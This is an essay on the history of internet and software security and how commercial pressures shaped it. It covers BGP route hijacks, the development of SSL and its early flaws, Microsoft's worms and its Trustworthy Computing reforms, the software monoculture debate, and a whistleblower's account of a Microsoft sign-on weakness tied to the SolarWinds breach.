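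The result was the Border Gateway Protocol, or BGP. Each independently run network, such as a telephone company's or a university's, has a number and one or more blocks of internet addresses, and announces to its neighbours that it can deliver traffic to those addresses. Each neighbour may add its own number to the announcement and pass it on. Sharon Goldberg's *Why Is It Taking So Long to Secure Internet Routing?* (2014) gives the example of a block belonging to Verizon Wireless. Network 22394 announces it, network 6167 passes it on as "6167, 22394", and network 3356 passes it on as "3356, 6167, 22394". A network discards any route that already includes its own number, which prevents traffic from going round in circles.

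Nothing in this procedure checks whether the first announcement is true. The original specification, *A Border Gateway Protocol (BGP)* (Lougheed and Rekhter, 1989), had a field for neighbouring networks to prove their identity to each other, but a zero in that field meant no authentication. Even a neighbour that has proved its identity can announce addresses that belong to someone else. Geoff Huston explains in *The Border Gateway Protocol, 25 years on* that the designers saw little to gain from securing the connections because they expected BGP to carry public information. They included no protection for the content of the announcements.

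In February 2008 the Pakistani authorities ordered YouTube blocked in the country. Pakistan Telecom complied by announcing to networks inside Pakistan that 256 of YouTube's addresses were its own. YouTube was announcing a block of 1,024 addresses that included these, but routers always use the announcement for the smaller block. The false announcement then leaked to PCCW, the company that connected Pakistan Telecom to the rest of the world, and PCCW passed it on. Within minutes, at least two-thirds of the internet was sending requests for YouTube to Pakistan, where they got no further. Engineers at several companies had to fix the problem by hand.

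Deliberate diversions can be harder for users to notice, because an attacker with a working route to the real destination can read the traffic and then send it on. Goldberg cites several short diversions of this kind through networks in Iceland and Belarus in 2013. But an outsider often can't tell an attack from a mistake. China Telecom announced 15% of the internet's address blocks as its own for 18 minutes in 2010, and there was no evidence that this was anything but a configuration error.

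BGP is a less clear test of commercial pressure than Clark's list, because its designers worked for companies that sold network equipment. But there is no sign that they left out security to beat a competitor. According to the Internet Hall of Fame, they wanted to remove the limits on the network's growth, and the main US backbone had 13 nodes at the time. An academic network growing as fast would have needed those limits removed just as urgently.

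### Why nobody replaced BGP

The lack of security was no longer an oversight by June 1999, when *BGP Security Analysis* (Murphy, 1999) described the vulnerabilities and proposed several remedies. *BGP Security Vulnerabilities Analysis* (Murphy, 2006) reported that BGP still had no mechanism for checking whether a network had the authority to announce an address block. By then the standard required equipment to support a password-based check between neighbours, but operators had to switch it on, and it did not stop a genuine neighbour from announcing false routes.

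Meanwhile the internet had become very hard to change. The ISP Column's *Happy Birthday BGP* (2019), also by Huston, estimates that BGP's designers planned for about 500 networks and 10,000 address blocks. By 2019 it was handling about 70,000 networks and nearly a million blocks. A new protocol would have to be enormously better to justify the cost of replacing BGP everywhere. The whole industry is therefore locked in to BGP, though no vendor profits from the lock-in.

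Engineers did change BGP when growth was at stake. In 1994, the list of routes was growing so fast that routers might not have been able to handle it, so engineers changed how BGP described address blocks, and the list shrank by 10% within six weeks. Later, when network numbers were running out, operators moved to longer ones without all having to switch on the same day. Size and technical difficulty therefore do not fully explain the slow progress on security. Operators needed the growth fixes to stay in business, but they could carry on for years with insecure routes.

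Commerce also made BGP's existing design more attractive. BGP lets a network choose its routes according to its contracts and costs without disclosing either. The ISP Column argues that any successor would have to offer the same privacy.

### Opening the network to business

The 13-node backbone belonged to NSFNET, a network funded by the US National Science Foundation. Its rules limited its use to research and education. Under the 1992 version, a company's researchers could use the network for open scholarly work, and a supplier could announce a new product for research or teaching but could not advertise. The rules generally forbade for-profit activity.

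The rules applied to the backbone, but the foundation encouraged the regional networks connected to it to take commercial customers, hoping their fees would reduce the cost for everyone. It also knew that companies that couldn't use the backbone would need another one, and private firms built several. In 1991 three of them set up an exchange where they could pass commercial traffic to each other without using NSFNET. In 1992 Congress let the foundation support networks that also carried other kinds of traffic, provided that research and education benefited. On 30 April 1995 the foundation retired the backbone, and commercial networks took over its traffic.

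Opening the internet to business brought in millions of people who had no connection to one another, and gave thieves more to steal. BGP and the other early protocols were designed for a community whose members largely trusted each other, as APNIC Labs' *A Survey on Securing Inter-Domain Routing Part 1* points out. But commerce also brought in companies that would lose sales if customers were afraid to use the network.

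### Encryption for online shopping

One of these companies was Netscape, founded in 1994, which made the most popular web browser of the mid-1990s. It earned money by selling software to businesses that wanted to run websites. Those businesses wanted to take orders online, but customers were reluctant to type in a card number that would cross several strangers' networks in readable form.

Netscape responded with the Secure Sockets Layer, or SSL. When a browser connects to a shop, the shop's computer sends a certificate. This is a statement, signed by a company the browser trusts, that a particular cryptographic key belongs to the shop's website. The browser uses this key to agree on a second, secret key with the shop, and both sides use the secret key to encrypt everything they send. Shoppers did not have to install anything extra or understand how it worked. Netscape initially sold security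 as a premium feature, charging $1,495 for its ordinary web server software and $5,000 for the version with SSL. It also published the specification, and competitors adopted it.

Version 1 of the protocol had serious flaws, and Netscape never released it. Version 2 came out in 1995 but didn't properly protect the opening exchange between browser and server, so an attacker who could alter the traffic could make both sides use the weakest encryption they had in common. Netscape and an outside consultant, Paul Kocher, largely redesigned the protocol for version 3, released in 1996. The Internet Engineering Task Force then took it over and published a revised version in 1999 as Transport Layer Security. Web addresses that begin with "https" use later versions of it.

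Netscape had also made a mistake in its own program. Encryption is secure only if the secret key is unpredictable. In September 1995 Ian Goldberg and David Wagner, graduate students at Berkeley, worked out how the browser chose its keys. On Unix machines it started from the time of day and two numbers that the operating system assigns to running programs. Someone with an account on the same machine could look up the two numbers and tell the time to the nearest second by watching the traffic. That left a million possible values for the microseconds, and a computer could try them all in under a minute.

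An attacker without an account also had to guess the two program numbers. The browser combined them in a way that allowed about 2²⁷ results, and a million is roughly 2²⁰, so there were about

2²⁷ × 2²⁰ = 2⁴⁷

possible starting points. A good 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possibilities. The customer had no way to see the difference, since the browser looked exactly the same with a strong key as with a weak one.

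Commercial haste is a plausible explanation. Netscape was less than 18 months old and had sold shares to the public only the month before. But generating random numbers is difficult, and programmers without commercial deadlines have made similar mistakes. Netscape's response is better evidence of the effect of commercial pressure. The company was selling secure shopping and needed a reputation for security. It issued a repair within days, and in October it began paying people who found bugs in the test version of its next browser.

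### The 40-bit limit

Even with perfect random numbers, Netscape could not legally give most of the world strong encryption. The US government classed it as a munition, and in practice companies could easily export such software only if its secret keys were no longer than 40 bits. Netscape therefore made an American version with 128-bit keys and an export version that also used 128-bit keys but sent 88 of the bits unencrypted, leaving 40 secret. Many Americans also ended up with the export version because it was easier to get.

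A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, found a key in eight days by trying values in turn on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. Netscape replied that the attack would have cost about $10,000 in computing time, more than most stolen card numbers were worth. This was a fair point about card theft, but not about companies with trade secrets or people hiding from their governments. Netscape also blamed the weakness on the export rules and wanted the government to relax them, so in this case a company with a commercial interest was asking for better security and government rules were blocking it.

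The government argued that strong encryption in every browser would make it harder for intelligence agencies to read foreign communications. It lifted most of its restrictions on mass-market products in 2000, but in 2015 researchers found that many web servers still accepted the deliberately weak keys of the 1990s, and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

SSL also protected less than many customers probably assumed. It encrypted a card number on its way to the shop but did not protect the number once the shop had stored it. Spafford, who had analysed the Morris worm, compared this to sending an armoured car from someone living in a cardboard box to someone living on a park bench.

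### Encrypted websites and verified routes

Most web traffic is now encrypted. Google reported that encrypted pages rose from 30–45% of page loads in its Chrome browser in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, and in October 2025 it said the share had changed little since. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues certificates, put the share among Firefox users in late 2025 at around 80% worldwide and 95% in the United States. The two browsers have different users, which may explain some of the gap.

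Origin validation is a partial remedy for false route announcements. The holder of an address block publishes a signed record of which network may announce it, and other networks can reject any announcement that contradicts the record. According to Sharon Goldberg, these records covered about 4% of routes in 2014. A monitor run by NIST, the US standards agency, showed coverage passing 50% in May 2024 for routes in IPv4, the older of the internet's two address systems. Coverage was still only slightly above half in 2025.

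The web figures count visits, so a few popular sites weigh heavily, while the routing figure counts every route equally, regardless of the network's size. A routing record also helps only where other networks check it. Web encryption was slow to spread at first. Twenty years after Netscape introduced SSL, most page loads still went without it, whereas origin validation covered half of all routes about 13 years after its introduction. The striking difference is how fast encryption spread between 2015 and 2020.

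Before then, a website that took payments had good reason to encrypt, but a newspaper or a blog did not. A certificate could cost tens or hundreds of dollars a year and took some skill to install, and most of the benefit went to visitors rather than the site's owner. In 2015, Let's Encrypt, set up by people from Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the University of Michigan, began issuing free certificates, with software that could install and renew them automatically. Sponsors, including large technology companies, funded it.

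Browser makers then put pressure on sites that did not encrypt. They restricted some new features to encrypted sites, and in 2018 Chrome began labelling all other sites "Not secure". Owners who had ignored the risk to visitors now had to worry that the label would scare them away. Google announced that from October 2026 Chrome would by default ask users for permission before opening an unencrypted public site for the first time. Google had commercial reasons to promote encryption, since its business depends on people trusting the web, and encryption stops internet providers from inserting advertisements into its pages. Encryption was already spreading after the 2013 revelations of mass surveillance when these measures began, so it is hard to measure how much the measures contributed.

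No company has this kind of power over routing. In the YouTube case, PCCW could have stopped the false route with a filter, which lists the addresses that each customer may announce. Goldberg calls the incentives for filtering "lopsided". PCCW would have paid for the filter, while most of the benefit would have gone to YouTube and to other companies' customers. Her group calculated that proper filters at every provider with at least 25 customer networks would prevent at least 48% of the internet's networks from launching such attacks or causing such accidents. In terms of the rule for delaying a release, PCCW's share of the harm was close to zero.

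Networks have better incentives to adopt origin validation. A network that publishes a record protects its own addresses, and one that checks records protects its customers from false routes, including those from networks that aren't its customers. AT&T began rejecting invalid routes from other large networks in 2019, and several major carriers followed. Records become more useful to their owners as more networks check them, so the network effect favours security. But some operators fear the new risk that a mistaken record, or one altered under a court order, could cut off legitimate traffic.

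It also leaves a gap, because an attacker can claim to be next to the rightful network and announce a short route that ends in the correct number, and the announcement will match the record. Another protocol, BGPsec, would prevent this by having every network on the route sign the announcement, but routers would have to do far more computing. The first network to install BGPsec pays for the equipment and gains almost nothing until the other networks along its routes install it too, whereas a website that installs a certificate protects its visitors whatever other websites do.

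## Windows and web browsers, 1995 to 2008

While Netscape was adding encryption to the web, Microsoft was trying to take the browser market from it. Windows ran on most of the world's personal computers, so Microsoft's security decisions affected more people than those of almost any other software company. Until 2001 Microsoft generally put features and convenience ahead of security. In January 2002 it announced that security would come first, and it spent a great deal of money on the change. Because the company and most of its code stayed the same, Windows is a good test of whether a change in incentives can affect security.

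### Choices that favoured developers

Windows sold partly because it ran more programs than its rivals, and Microsoft tried not to make work harder for the developers of those programs. Windows 95 let almost any program change any file on the computer. Later versions could restrict a program to what an ordinary user needed, but Windows XP Home, released in 2001, still gave whoever set up the computer an administrator account, which had full control over the machine. Many existing programs did not work properly without one. An attacker who took over any program running in such an account controlled the whole computer.

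Microsoft also switched on features that many customers never used. Windows 2000 Server came with a web server, Internet Information Services (IIS), already installed. Customers didn't have to find and install it, but attackers could target it even on machines that had no website.

Word and Excel documents could contain macros, small programs that companies used to automate their paperwork, so opening a document from a stranger could run a program. In March 1999 the Melissa virus arrived as a Word document and, once opened, emailed itself to the first 50 people in the victim's address book. In *Results, Not Resolutions* (Schneier on Security, 2002), the security experts Bruce Schneier and Adam Shostack blamed Microsoft for creating email viruses by letting its mail programs run commands automatically. This goes a little too far, since Melissa's victims had to open the attachment, but opening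 a document had not previously been dangerous.

ActiveX came out of Microsoft's competition with Netscape. Netscape's browser could run Java applets, small programs that a web page sent to the visitor's computer. Java ran them in a sandbox, a restricted environment that normally kept them from accessing the visitor's files. Internet Explorer 3, released in August 1996, could also run ActiveX controls, which were ordinary Windows components. Developers could reuse code they already had, and a control could do anything the user could do. The browser showed who had signed the control and asked the user whether to run it, but a signature does not prove that a program is safe. In early 1997, members of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' group, demonstrated a control that looked for the accounting program Quicken and added a bank transfer to its list of payments. Java's sandbox had holes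 too, and Netscape's own plug-ins ran without one, but Java was at least designed to contain hostile programs.

In December 1996 Jim Allchin, a senior Windows executive, wrote to a colleague that copying Netscape would not be enough to beat it and that Microsoft had to "leverage Windows more", according to documents from the US government's antitrust case. Microsoft then built its browser into Windows. In 1999 Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson found that Microsoft had combined the two more closely than customers' interests required, and that this made it easier for a virus that got in through the browser to infect the rest of the system. Allchin was writing about market share, not security, so it is an inference that Microsoft's managers knew they were endangering customers and went ahead anyway.

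Former employees describe neglect more than calculation. One of them, writing in BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo* (2012), summed up the earlier period as "Security as Low Priority". Steven Lipner, who had cancelled Digital's secure VAX system in 1990, later joined Microsoft. He recalled in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner* that the company's Secure Windows Initiative began with two or three people, who were supposed to check all the Windows code for security bugs. He called this approach "completely naive".

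### Code Red and Nimda

On 19 July 2001 a worm called Code Red infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours, as Moore, Shannon and Brown found in *Code-Red* (2002). It exploited a flaw in IIS that the security company eEye had announced on 18 June. Moore and colleagues date Microsoft's patch to 26 June, 23 days before the outbreak, but Microsoft's bulletin is dated 18 June, which would make the gap 31 days. An earlier version had appeared on 12 July, but it spread slowly because every copy attacked the same addresses in the same order, whereas the 19 July version chose its targets at random.

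Code Red attacked web servers, but many of the infected machines were turned on at about eight in the morning and off in the evening. Companies do not usually turn off a working web server at night. Moore and colleagues suspected that these were office computers whose users did not know they were running web servers and, if so, it is hard to call those users careless.

Other owners were slow to install the patch even after plenty of warning. From 24 July the researchers tested a random 10,000 of the infected machines each day. The number with the patch rose by an average of only 1.5% a day until the end of the month, despite heavy news coverage and predictions that the worm would start spreading again on 1 August. When it did, the share of patched machines rose from 32% to 64%. By 14 August, owners had patched 81% of the infected machines with university (.edu) addresses but only 56% of those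 with .com addresses. This is weak evidence about the effect of commerce, because many .com addresses belonged to home users of commercial internet providers. The networks with the most infected machines, as many as 200 at once, belonged to Microsoft itself.

Nimda followed on 18 September. It spread through email, shared folders and infected websites, and by attacking IIS directly. Of the two main flaws it exploited, the one in Internet Explorer had had a patch for almost six months and the one in IIS for 11 months. Estimates of the number of infected machines vary widely, partly because researchers who watched for random attacks on web servers could see only one of the ways it spread.

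### Gates's memo and the halt in development

Some customers began to reconsider using IIS after the two worms, according to Michael Howard, a security engineer whose recollections Microsoft published 20 years later. The research firm Gartner advised companies hit by both worms to start looking for alternatives immediately. One alternative, the free web server Apache, already ran more websites than IIS.

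In October 2001 the developers of .NET, Microsoft's new platform for building programs and internet services, found security bugs. They stopped other work to take training and search for more. In December Howard spent two hours explaining vulnerabilities to Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, and gave him a copy of a book he had co-written on secure programming. Windows XP, only a few months old, also had a serious flaw. Route Fifty's *When software development produces a lemon, make lemonade* (2014) quotes a Microsoft executive recalling that the company had to bus in engineers to answer customers' calls.

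On 15 January 2002 Gates sent all employees a memo on "Trustworthy Computing". He wrote that Microsoft had attracted users by adding features and making its platform easy to extend, but that when features and security conflicted, "we need to choose security". Fisher (2002), in *Gates*, reports that the company had already promised better security twice in the previous year, and that users were sceptical. One engineer at a software company told him that Microsoft's security was "a catastrophe".

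This promise cost more to keep. In February Microsoft stopped writing new Windows code and had more than 8,500 engineers review the existing code. (Anderson's textbook puts the halt in 2003.) Gates said the company had expected the review to take 30 days, but it took nearly twice as long and cost over $100m (Olavsrud, 2002, *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing*). That is about $5,900 per engineer per month, so the figure seems to cover wages and probably excludes any sales Microsoft lost by shipping late. The review cost roughly 0.35% of the company's revenue that year, which was about $28bn. According to Howard, security work also delayed Windows Server 2003, the next version for servers, by nine months.

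### The Security Development Lifecycle

Microsoft next turned the emergency review into a routine, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), which Lipner and Howard (2005) describe in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*. At the start of a project, a central security team assigned the developers an adviser, known as the "security buddy". During design, the developers listed the parts of the program that an attacker could reach. For each component, they worked out what it had to protect, how someone might attack it and how to prevent that. This exercise was called threat modelling, and the security team valued it more than any other step.

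While writing the program, developers read one another's code and used software to scan it for common mistakes. They also used "fuzzing" tools, which feed a program malformed data to see whether it fails. When the program was complete enough for outside testing, the whole team stopped other work to review its security again, including code inherited from earlier versions. Two to six months before release, the central team carried out a Final Security Review, which the developers could not do themselves. After release, Microsoft looked for the cause of each reported vulnerability and updated its tools and training.

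By 2005 Microsoft was making its Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) compulsory for software that handled personal data, connected to a network or was meant for organisations. Games for very young children were exempt. Microsoft trained its engineers in security because new graduates generally did not know how to write secure programs. Engineers had to take the training every year because attacks and defences kept changing.

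The SDL also required developers to assume that some flaws would remain despite these measures, so they had to switch off features that most people did not need and give programs as few rights as possible. This reversed some of the design choices of the 1990s.

Lipner had seen at Digital how long outsiders could take to evaluate a secure system. Under the SDL, Microsoft's own staff checked products during development, which was quicker and found problems while they were still easy to fix. But this gave customers less help in telling a secure product from an insecure one, because they got no independent rating and had to rely on Microsoft's reputation and each product's record after release.

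### Weighing the results

Schneier and Shostack had anticipated this difficulty. A week after the memo, they published a list of changes that outsiders could check, because "in security, what matters are results." They wanted Microsoft to take macros out of documents, install as few features as possible by default, stop running server programs with administrator rights, and publish new protocols a year before using them.

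Microsoft followed some of these recommendations. Windows Server 2003 did not install IIS by default, and it ran websites with fewer privileges. But Office documents continued to carry macros for years, and Microsoft never adopted the one-year wait. Schneier and Shostack also wanted Microsoft to drop automatic updates until it could deliver them securely and reliably. Microsoft expanded them instead, and they became one of the main defences against worms.

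Microsoft's own counts show a large improvement. Windows Server 2003 needed nine security bulletins rated "critical" or "important" in its first 320 days on the market, compared with 40 for Windows 2000 Server, a fall of 78%. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* gives totals of 24 and 62, a fall of 61%, so the counts evidently cover different things. Howard told Microsoft's press office that there were 63% fewer critical or important vulnerabilities in the first year. The improvement was most striking in IIS, the program that Code Red had attacked. The new version needed one bulletin in two years, for a component that was off by default.

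Such counts have several weaknesses. One bulletin can cover many vulnerabilities. Network World reported that a bulletin of April 2004 covered 14, in versions of Windows from 98 to Server 2003. Microsoft also rated the bulletins itself, and it rated those for Windows 2000 in retrospect. Researchers may have paid less attention to a new product that few people were using yet. Lipner and Howard themselves thought it was too early for conclusive claims. A more independent evaluation, made by the NSA several years later for Windows 7, found that the number of publicly recorded vulnerabilities in Microsoft products had declined since the company adopted the SDL.

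Counts for new versions are also a poor guide to the machines people owned. MCPmag's *Viewpoint* (2003) predicted that servers designed under the new policy would take several years to make up even half of those in use, and that desktop computers would take longer. Two worms soon showed how much this slow replacement mattered.

The Slammer worm appeared on 25 January 2003 and attacked SQL Server, Microsoft's database program. It reached most of its victims within ten minutes and disrupted cash machines and airline check-in. Some victims did not know they had the database, because other programs included a version of it. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, but it had released the first SQL Server update to come out of its security review only a week before the attack.

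The Blaster worm of August 2003 was more embarrassing. It exploited a flaw in Windows itself that the 2002 review had missed and that was also in Windows Server 2003. Windows XP included a firewall that would have blocked the worm, but Microsoft had left it off by default.

| Worm | Main outbreak | Software attacked | How long a patch had been available | Machines infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
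| Code Red | 19 July 2001 | IIS | 23 to 31 days | More than 359,000 |
| Nimda | 18 September 2001 | IIS and Internet Explorer | Almost 6 months and 11 months | Estimates vary widely |
| Slammer | 25 January 2003 | SQL Server | 6 months | At least 75,000 |
| Blaster | 11 August 2003 | Windows 2000 and XP | 26 days | Early estimates in the hundreds of thousands; Microsoft later said at least 8 million |

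A patch was available before each of these outbreaks, but installing patches promptly was hard work. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) counted 39 mandatory patches from Microsoft between January and mid-September 2003, about one every six or seven days. Some of them caused new problems. Companies that could not risk a breakdown tested each patch first, and many home users did not understand what patches were for.

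Windows XP Service Pack 2, released in August 2004, did more for these users than the earlier reforms. The free update turned on the firewall, pressed people to accept automatic updates and stopped websites from offering ActiveX controls until the user clicked on a warning bar. Microsoft had also rebuilt much of the system with protection against buffer overflows, a common error in which a program writes more data than its allotted memory can hold. The company moved engineers off the next version of Windows to finish the update.

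Large worm outbreaks became less frequent but did not end. Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, infected millions of Windows machines through a flaw that Microsoft had patched the month before. Attackers also turned to tricks that needed no flaw in Windows. They spread the Storm worm of 2007 largely by persuading people to open email attachments.

### Customers, rivals and conscience

Gates gave a commercial reason for the change. He wrote that without trustworthy software, people would not be "willing — or able" to use the company's other work. Microsoft was about to launch .NET, which depended on customers trusting it with their data.

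Conscience probably played a part for some of the people involved. Richard Purcell, head of Microsoft's privacy office, told a conference in February 2002 that Gates was "really annoyed by the incredible pain we put everyone through". Engineers such as Howard had been pushing for better security before Code Red. But the company gave them few resources until customers complained, so conscience alone does not explain the two-month halt.

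Complaints were riskier for Microsoft to ignore where it had rivals. Customers could replace IIS with Apache, and .NET competed with Java. Windows had very little competition on desktop computers, so its users had fewer ways to punish Microsoft. The 2002 review did include Windows XP, as Lipner told CODE Magazine, but the largest changes for desktop users came two and a half years later, after Blaster. This pattern suggests that customers' anger had the most effect where they could switch to a rival. The comparison is rough, because servers were also the worms' first targets.

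Microsoft could delay releases more easily because it lacked rivals. Under the rule for delaying a release, it had more reason to wait because the worms raised its share of the harm and its dominance limited the profit it lost by waiting. Geer and colleagues saw Microsoft's new willingness to postpone products as an admission that it had monopoly power and no longer needed to ship on time. The company was also moving customers to annual contracts, which brought in money whether or not a new version was ready. Anderson's "ship it on Tuesday" applies best to a firm still trying to win its market.

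### What happened after Internet Explorer won

By 2002 Internet Explorer had beaten Netscape and held more than 90% of the market. Microsoft moved many of the browser's developers to other projects, and released no major version between version 6 in August 2001 and version 7 in October 2006. It continued to issue patches, but did little about the underlying design until Service Pack 2. This suggests that competition was not the main cause of insecurity, because if it had been, the browser should have become safer once Netscape was beaten.

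In June 2004 attackers broke into websites that ran IIS and used them to infect visitors browsing with Internet Explorer. The US government's computer emergency team listed switching browsers as one possible precaution. Firefox 1.0 came out that November. It did not support ActiveX, and its maker, the non-profit Mozilla Foundation, promoted it as a safer choice. In February 2005 Gates announced that Internet Explorer 7 would be available for Windows XP. Microsoft had planned to offer its next browser only as part of a new version of Windows.

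The timing suggests that Firefox pushed Microsoft to act, though Service Pack 2 had already made Internet Explorer safer three months before Firefox 1.0. On Windows Vista, XP's successor, the new version of Internet Explorer ran with restricted rights. Google's Chrome, released in September 2008, went further by putting web pages in a sandbox and updating itself without asking the user. Chrome had few users by the end of that year, so most of its effect on competitors came later.

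Firefox looked safer than Internet Explorer when judged by how long users were exposed to known flaws, but not when judged by the number of vulnerabilities. In the first half of 2005, the security firm Symantec counted 25 confirmed vulnerabilities in Mozilla's browsers and 13 in Internet Explorer. Brian Krebs, then a reporter at the Washington Post, found that in 2006 code that could exploit a known, unpatched critical flaw was publicly available on 284 days for the older versions of Internet Explorer and on nine days for Firefox. Some of this difference reflects attackers' choices, because Internet Explorer had far more users and was therefore a more attractive target.

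Competition therefore had opposite effects on safety at different times. In 1996 Microsoft and Netscape competed mainly on features, and ActiveX was one result. By 2004 enough people had suffered from attacks that a browser could win users by being safer. It also helped that users could switch browsers for free in a few minutes, whereas replacing Windows usually meant replacing their other programs too. Firefox still depended on a profit-making company, since most of Mozilla's income soon came from Google, which paid for searches made through the browser.

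### The danger of a single dominant system

Geer and six other security experts blamed Microsoft's dominance itself. Windows ran on more than 90% of personal computers, so one exploit could work on nearly all of them. A field planted with a single crop, called a monoculture, is similarly vulnerable to a single disease. ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) reports that in 2002 two biologists compared Windows viruses with infections.

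According to Freedom to Tinker (2004), popular software suffers more from worms because attackers prefer a common target, and because a worm that picks addresses at random finds new victims faster when more of them are vulnerable. For example, the growth curve that Moore and colleagues fitted to the Code Red worm implies that each infected machine initially found about 1.6 new victims an hour, so infections doubled roughly every 26 minutes. With half as many vulnerable machines on the internet, that rate would have halved and infections would have doubled roughly every 52 minutes, giving defenders about twice as long to react.

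Geer and colleagues also argued that Microsoft maintained its dominance by tying its programs closely to Windows and to each other, and that this made Windows too complex to secure. They assumed that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code. Microsoft's operating systems had four to six times as much code as competing ones, so they concluded that Windows should have 15 to 35 times as many flaws. This estimate rests on their assumption rather than on a count of flaws. The code sizes are also hard to compare fairly, because Windows included programs that other companies supplied separately.

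They wanted governments to make Microsoft publish the details that competitors needed to work with its products. They also suggested that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in government or in any critical industry. A trade group that had opposed Microsoft in antitrust cases published the report, though the group said the authors had reached their conclusions independently. Dan Geer, the lead author, lost his job as chief technology officer of @stake, a security firm whose clients included Microsoft. The firm said he had not obtained its approval for the report, according to EDRi, a digital rights group.

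Microsoft's supporters and several independent analysts replied that diversity was too expensive or impractical. In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft noted that airlines save money by using only a few types of aircraft, even though one design fault could ground the whole fleet. RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) objected that a company with two systems has two sets of vulnerabilities to watch. Bradner (2004) accepted the warning but called it irrelevant, because a buyer would struggle to find more than three suitable systems. According to eWeek's *security experts debate danger of computing monoculture*, Scott Charney, Microsoft's security chief, argued in a debate with Geer that the world would need millions of operating systems if a very small share of machines could cause wide damage. The Slammer worm supports his point, since it disrupted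 banks and airlines with about 75,000 machines.

An invented example shows where the two sides differ. Suppose that each operating system has a 10% chance per year of an attack that disables every machine running it. If everyone uses the same system, there is a 10% chance of losing every machine. If two systems each run half the machines, and attacks on them are independent, that chance falls to 1%. The chance of losing at least half rises to 19%, and the average loss is still 10% of the machines. A government worried about a national emergency might accept that trade, but a company that wants to keep the same secret on both kinds of machine should not, because a thief needs to break into only one system and now has a 19% chance of doing so.

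Bruce Schneier was one of the seven authors but later found fault with their argument. Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, wrote that computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, antivirus programs and patches. The Storm worm, for example, had infected one to ten million of more than a billion possible victims. He also thought that experts could protect one system better than less skilled staff could protect two. Two systems were, in his view, little better than one, whereas potatoes in South America owe their resilience to hundreds of varieties.

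Software can create that kind of variety automatically. Windows Vista placed parts of the system at one of 256 positions in memory, chosen at random when the computer started. An exploit that relied on one position would work on only about one machine in 256. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, argued that a monoculture with this sort of automated diversity was a sensible defence. When Microsoft announced the feature, Geer felt "total vindication", according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Microsoft, the dominant supplier, had given customers some of the diversity he had asked for without requiring them to buy or learn a second system.

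## Microsoft's cloud and the breaches of 2020 and 2023

The reform that followed Bill Gates's 2002 memo took place in a company that dominated its market and could postpone products without much harm to its business. When Satya Nadella became chief executive in 2014, he staked Microsoft's future on cloud computing, in which customers rent computing power and software that run in the supplier's data centres. Microsoft was far behind Amazon, the market leader, and under pressure to catch up. If the reform had depended on Microsoft's dominance, it should have weakened in the cloud business.

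A former employee alleges that Microsoft refused for business reasons to address a weakness that Russian spies later used in the 2020 breach. A government inquiry into the 2023 breach found that Microsoft's errors had let Chinese spies read American officials' email.

### Andrew Harris's warnings

Andrew Harris joined Microsoft in 2014 after nearly seven years working for the Defense Department. He told his story to ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, which published it in June 2024. In 2016, while investigating a break-in at a large technology company, he began to study Active Directory Federation Services, a Microsoft program that lets employees log on once and then use nearly all their work software, including software in the cloud. The program runs on the customer's own server, where it checks who the employee is and issues a token, a digital statement signed with a secret key.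 Cloud services accept any token with the right signature.

An intruder who takes over that server can steal the key and forge tokens for anyone in the organisation, including those with the most access. The forged tokens look genuine, so the break-in leaves little trace. The method works against Amazon's cloud as well as Microsoft's. In 2018 Harris learned from a colleague that it also defeats multifactor authentication, an extra login step such as a code sent by text message.

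Microsoft was telling customers that the cloud was the safest place for their data. But if a customer used this sign-on program, an attacker who broke into a server in the customer's own office could also reach the customer's data in the cloud.

Harris says he first reported the problem to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which decides what weaknesses the company needs to address. The centre declined to act because an attacker would already have to be inside the customer's server, which it regarded as the "security boundary". Former employees told ProPublica that this term had no formal definition at the time, and that the understaffed centre received hundreds or even thousands of reports a month. One of them, Nate Warfield, said that people in the cloud division earned promotions for releasing new features, not for fixing security bugs.

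Harris then went to the managers of the sign-on products. He accepted that a permanent solution would take time. Meanwhile, he wanted Microsoft to tell customers to turn off "seamless" single sign-on, which would make users log on a second time to reach the cloud. He says a product manager agreed that the problem was serious but gave him several reasons for refusing:

- A public warning would alert attackers to the weakness.
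- Federal employees had to log on with smart cards, which would no longer work for the cloud. Upsetting the government could cost Microsoft its chance of a Pentagon cloud contract worth billions of dollars.
- Customers of Okta, a competitor, had to log on twice, and Microsoft would lose its advantage over Okta if its own customers had to do the same.

Harris recalls the manager telling him that this was "a business decision, not a technical one".

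Some of these reasons would have made sense even without a profit motive, since a public warning helps attackers and federal employees needed their smart cards to work. But the contract and the competition with Okta are the sort of pressure that Ross Anderson described in markets with a dominant winner. Nick DiCola, one of Harris's bosses at the time, told ProPublica that product teams felt they had to do whatever it took to win new markets because customers "tend to buy that product forever".

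Several people support parts of Harris's account. DiCola confirms that he sent Harris to the response centre. Three colleagues, speaking anonymously, remember Harris complaining at the time that the product group would not act. A New York Police Department official confirms that Harris warned him about the weakness. It is therefore fairly clear that Harris raised the alarm, but he is ProPublica's only source for what the product manager told him. The manager did not return ProPublica's calls, and Microsoft neither disputed nor confirmed the account. Harris also has an interest in the matter, since he left Microsoft in August 2020 for a competitor, the security company CrowdStrike.

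### The SolarWinds campaign

Four months after Harris left, news broke of one of the largest espionage campaigns ever conducted against American computers. Russian government hackers had broken into SolarWinds, a Texas company that makes network management software, and hidden malicious code in its updates. Experts had been telling customers to install updates promptly since the worms of 2001, but customers who installed these updates gave the hackers a way in. The White House estimated that the campaign affected nine federal agencies and 100 companies (Redmondmag, 2021). Nearly a third of the victims had never used SolarWinds software and were breached in other ways.

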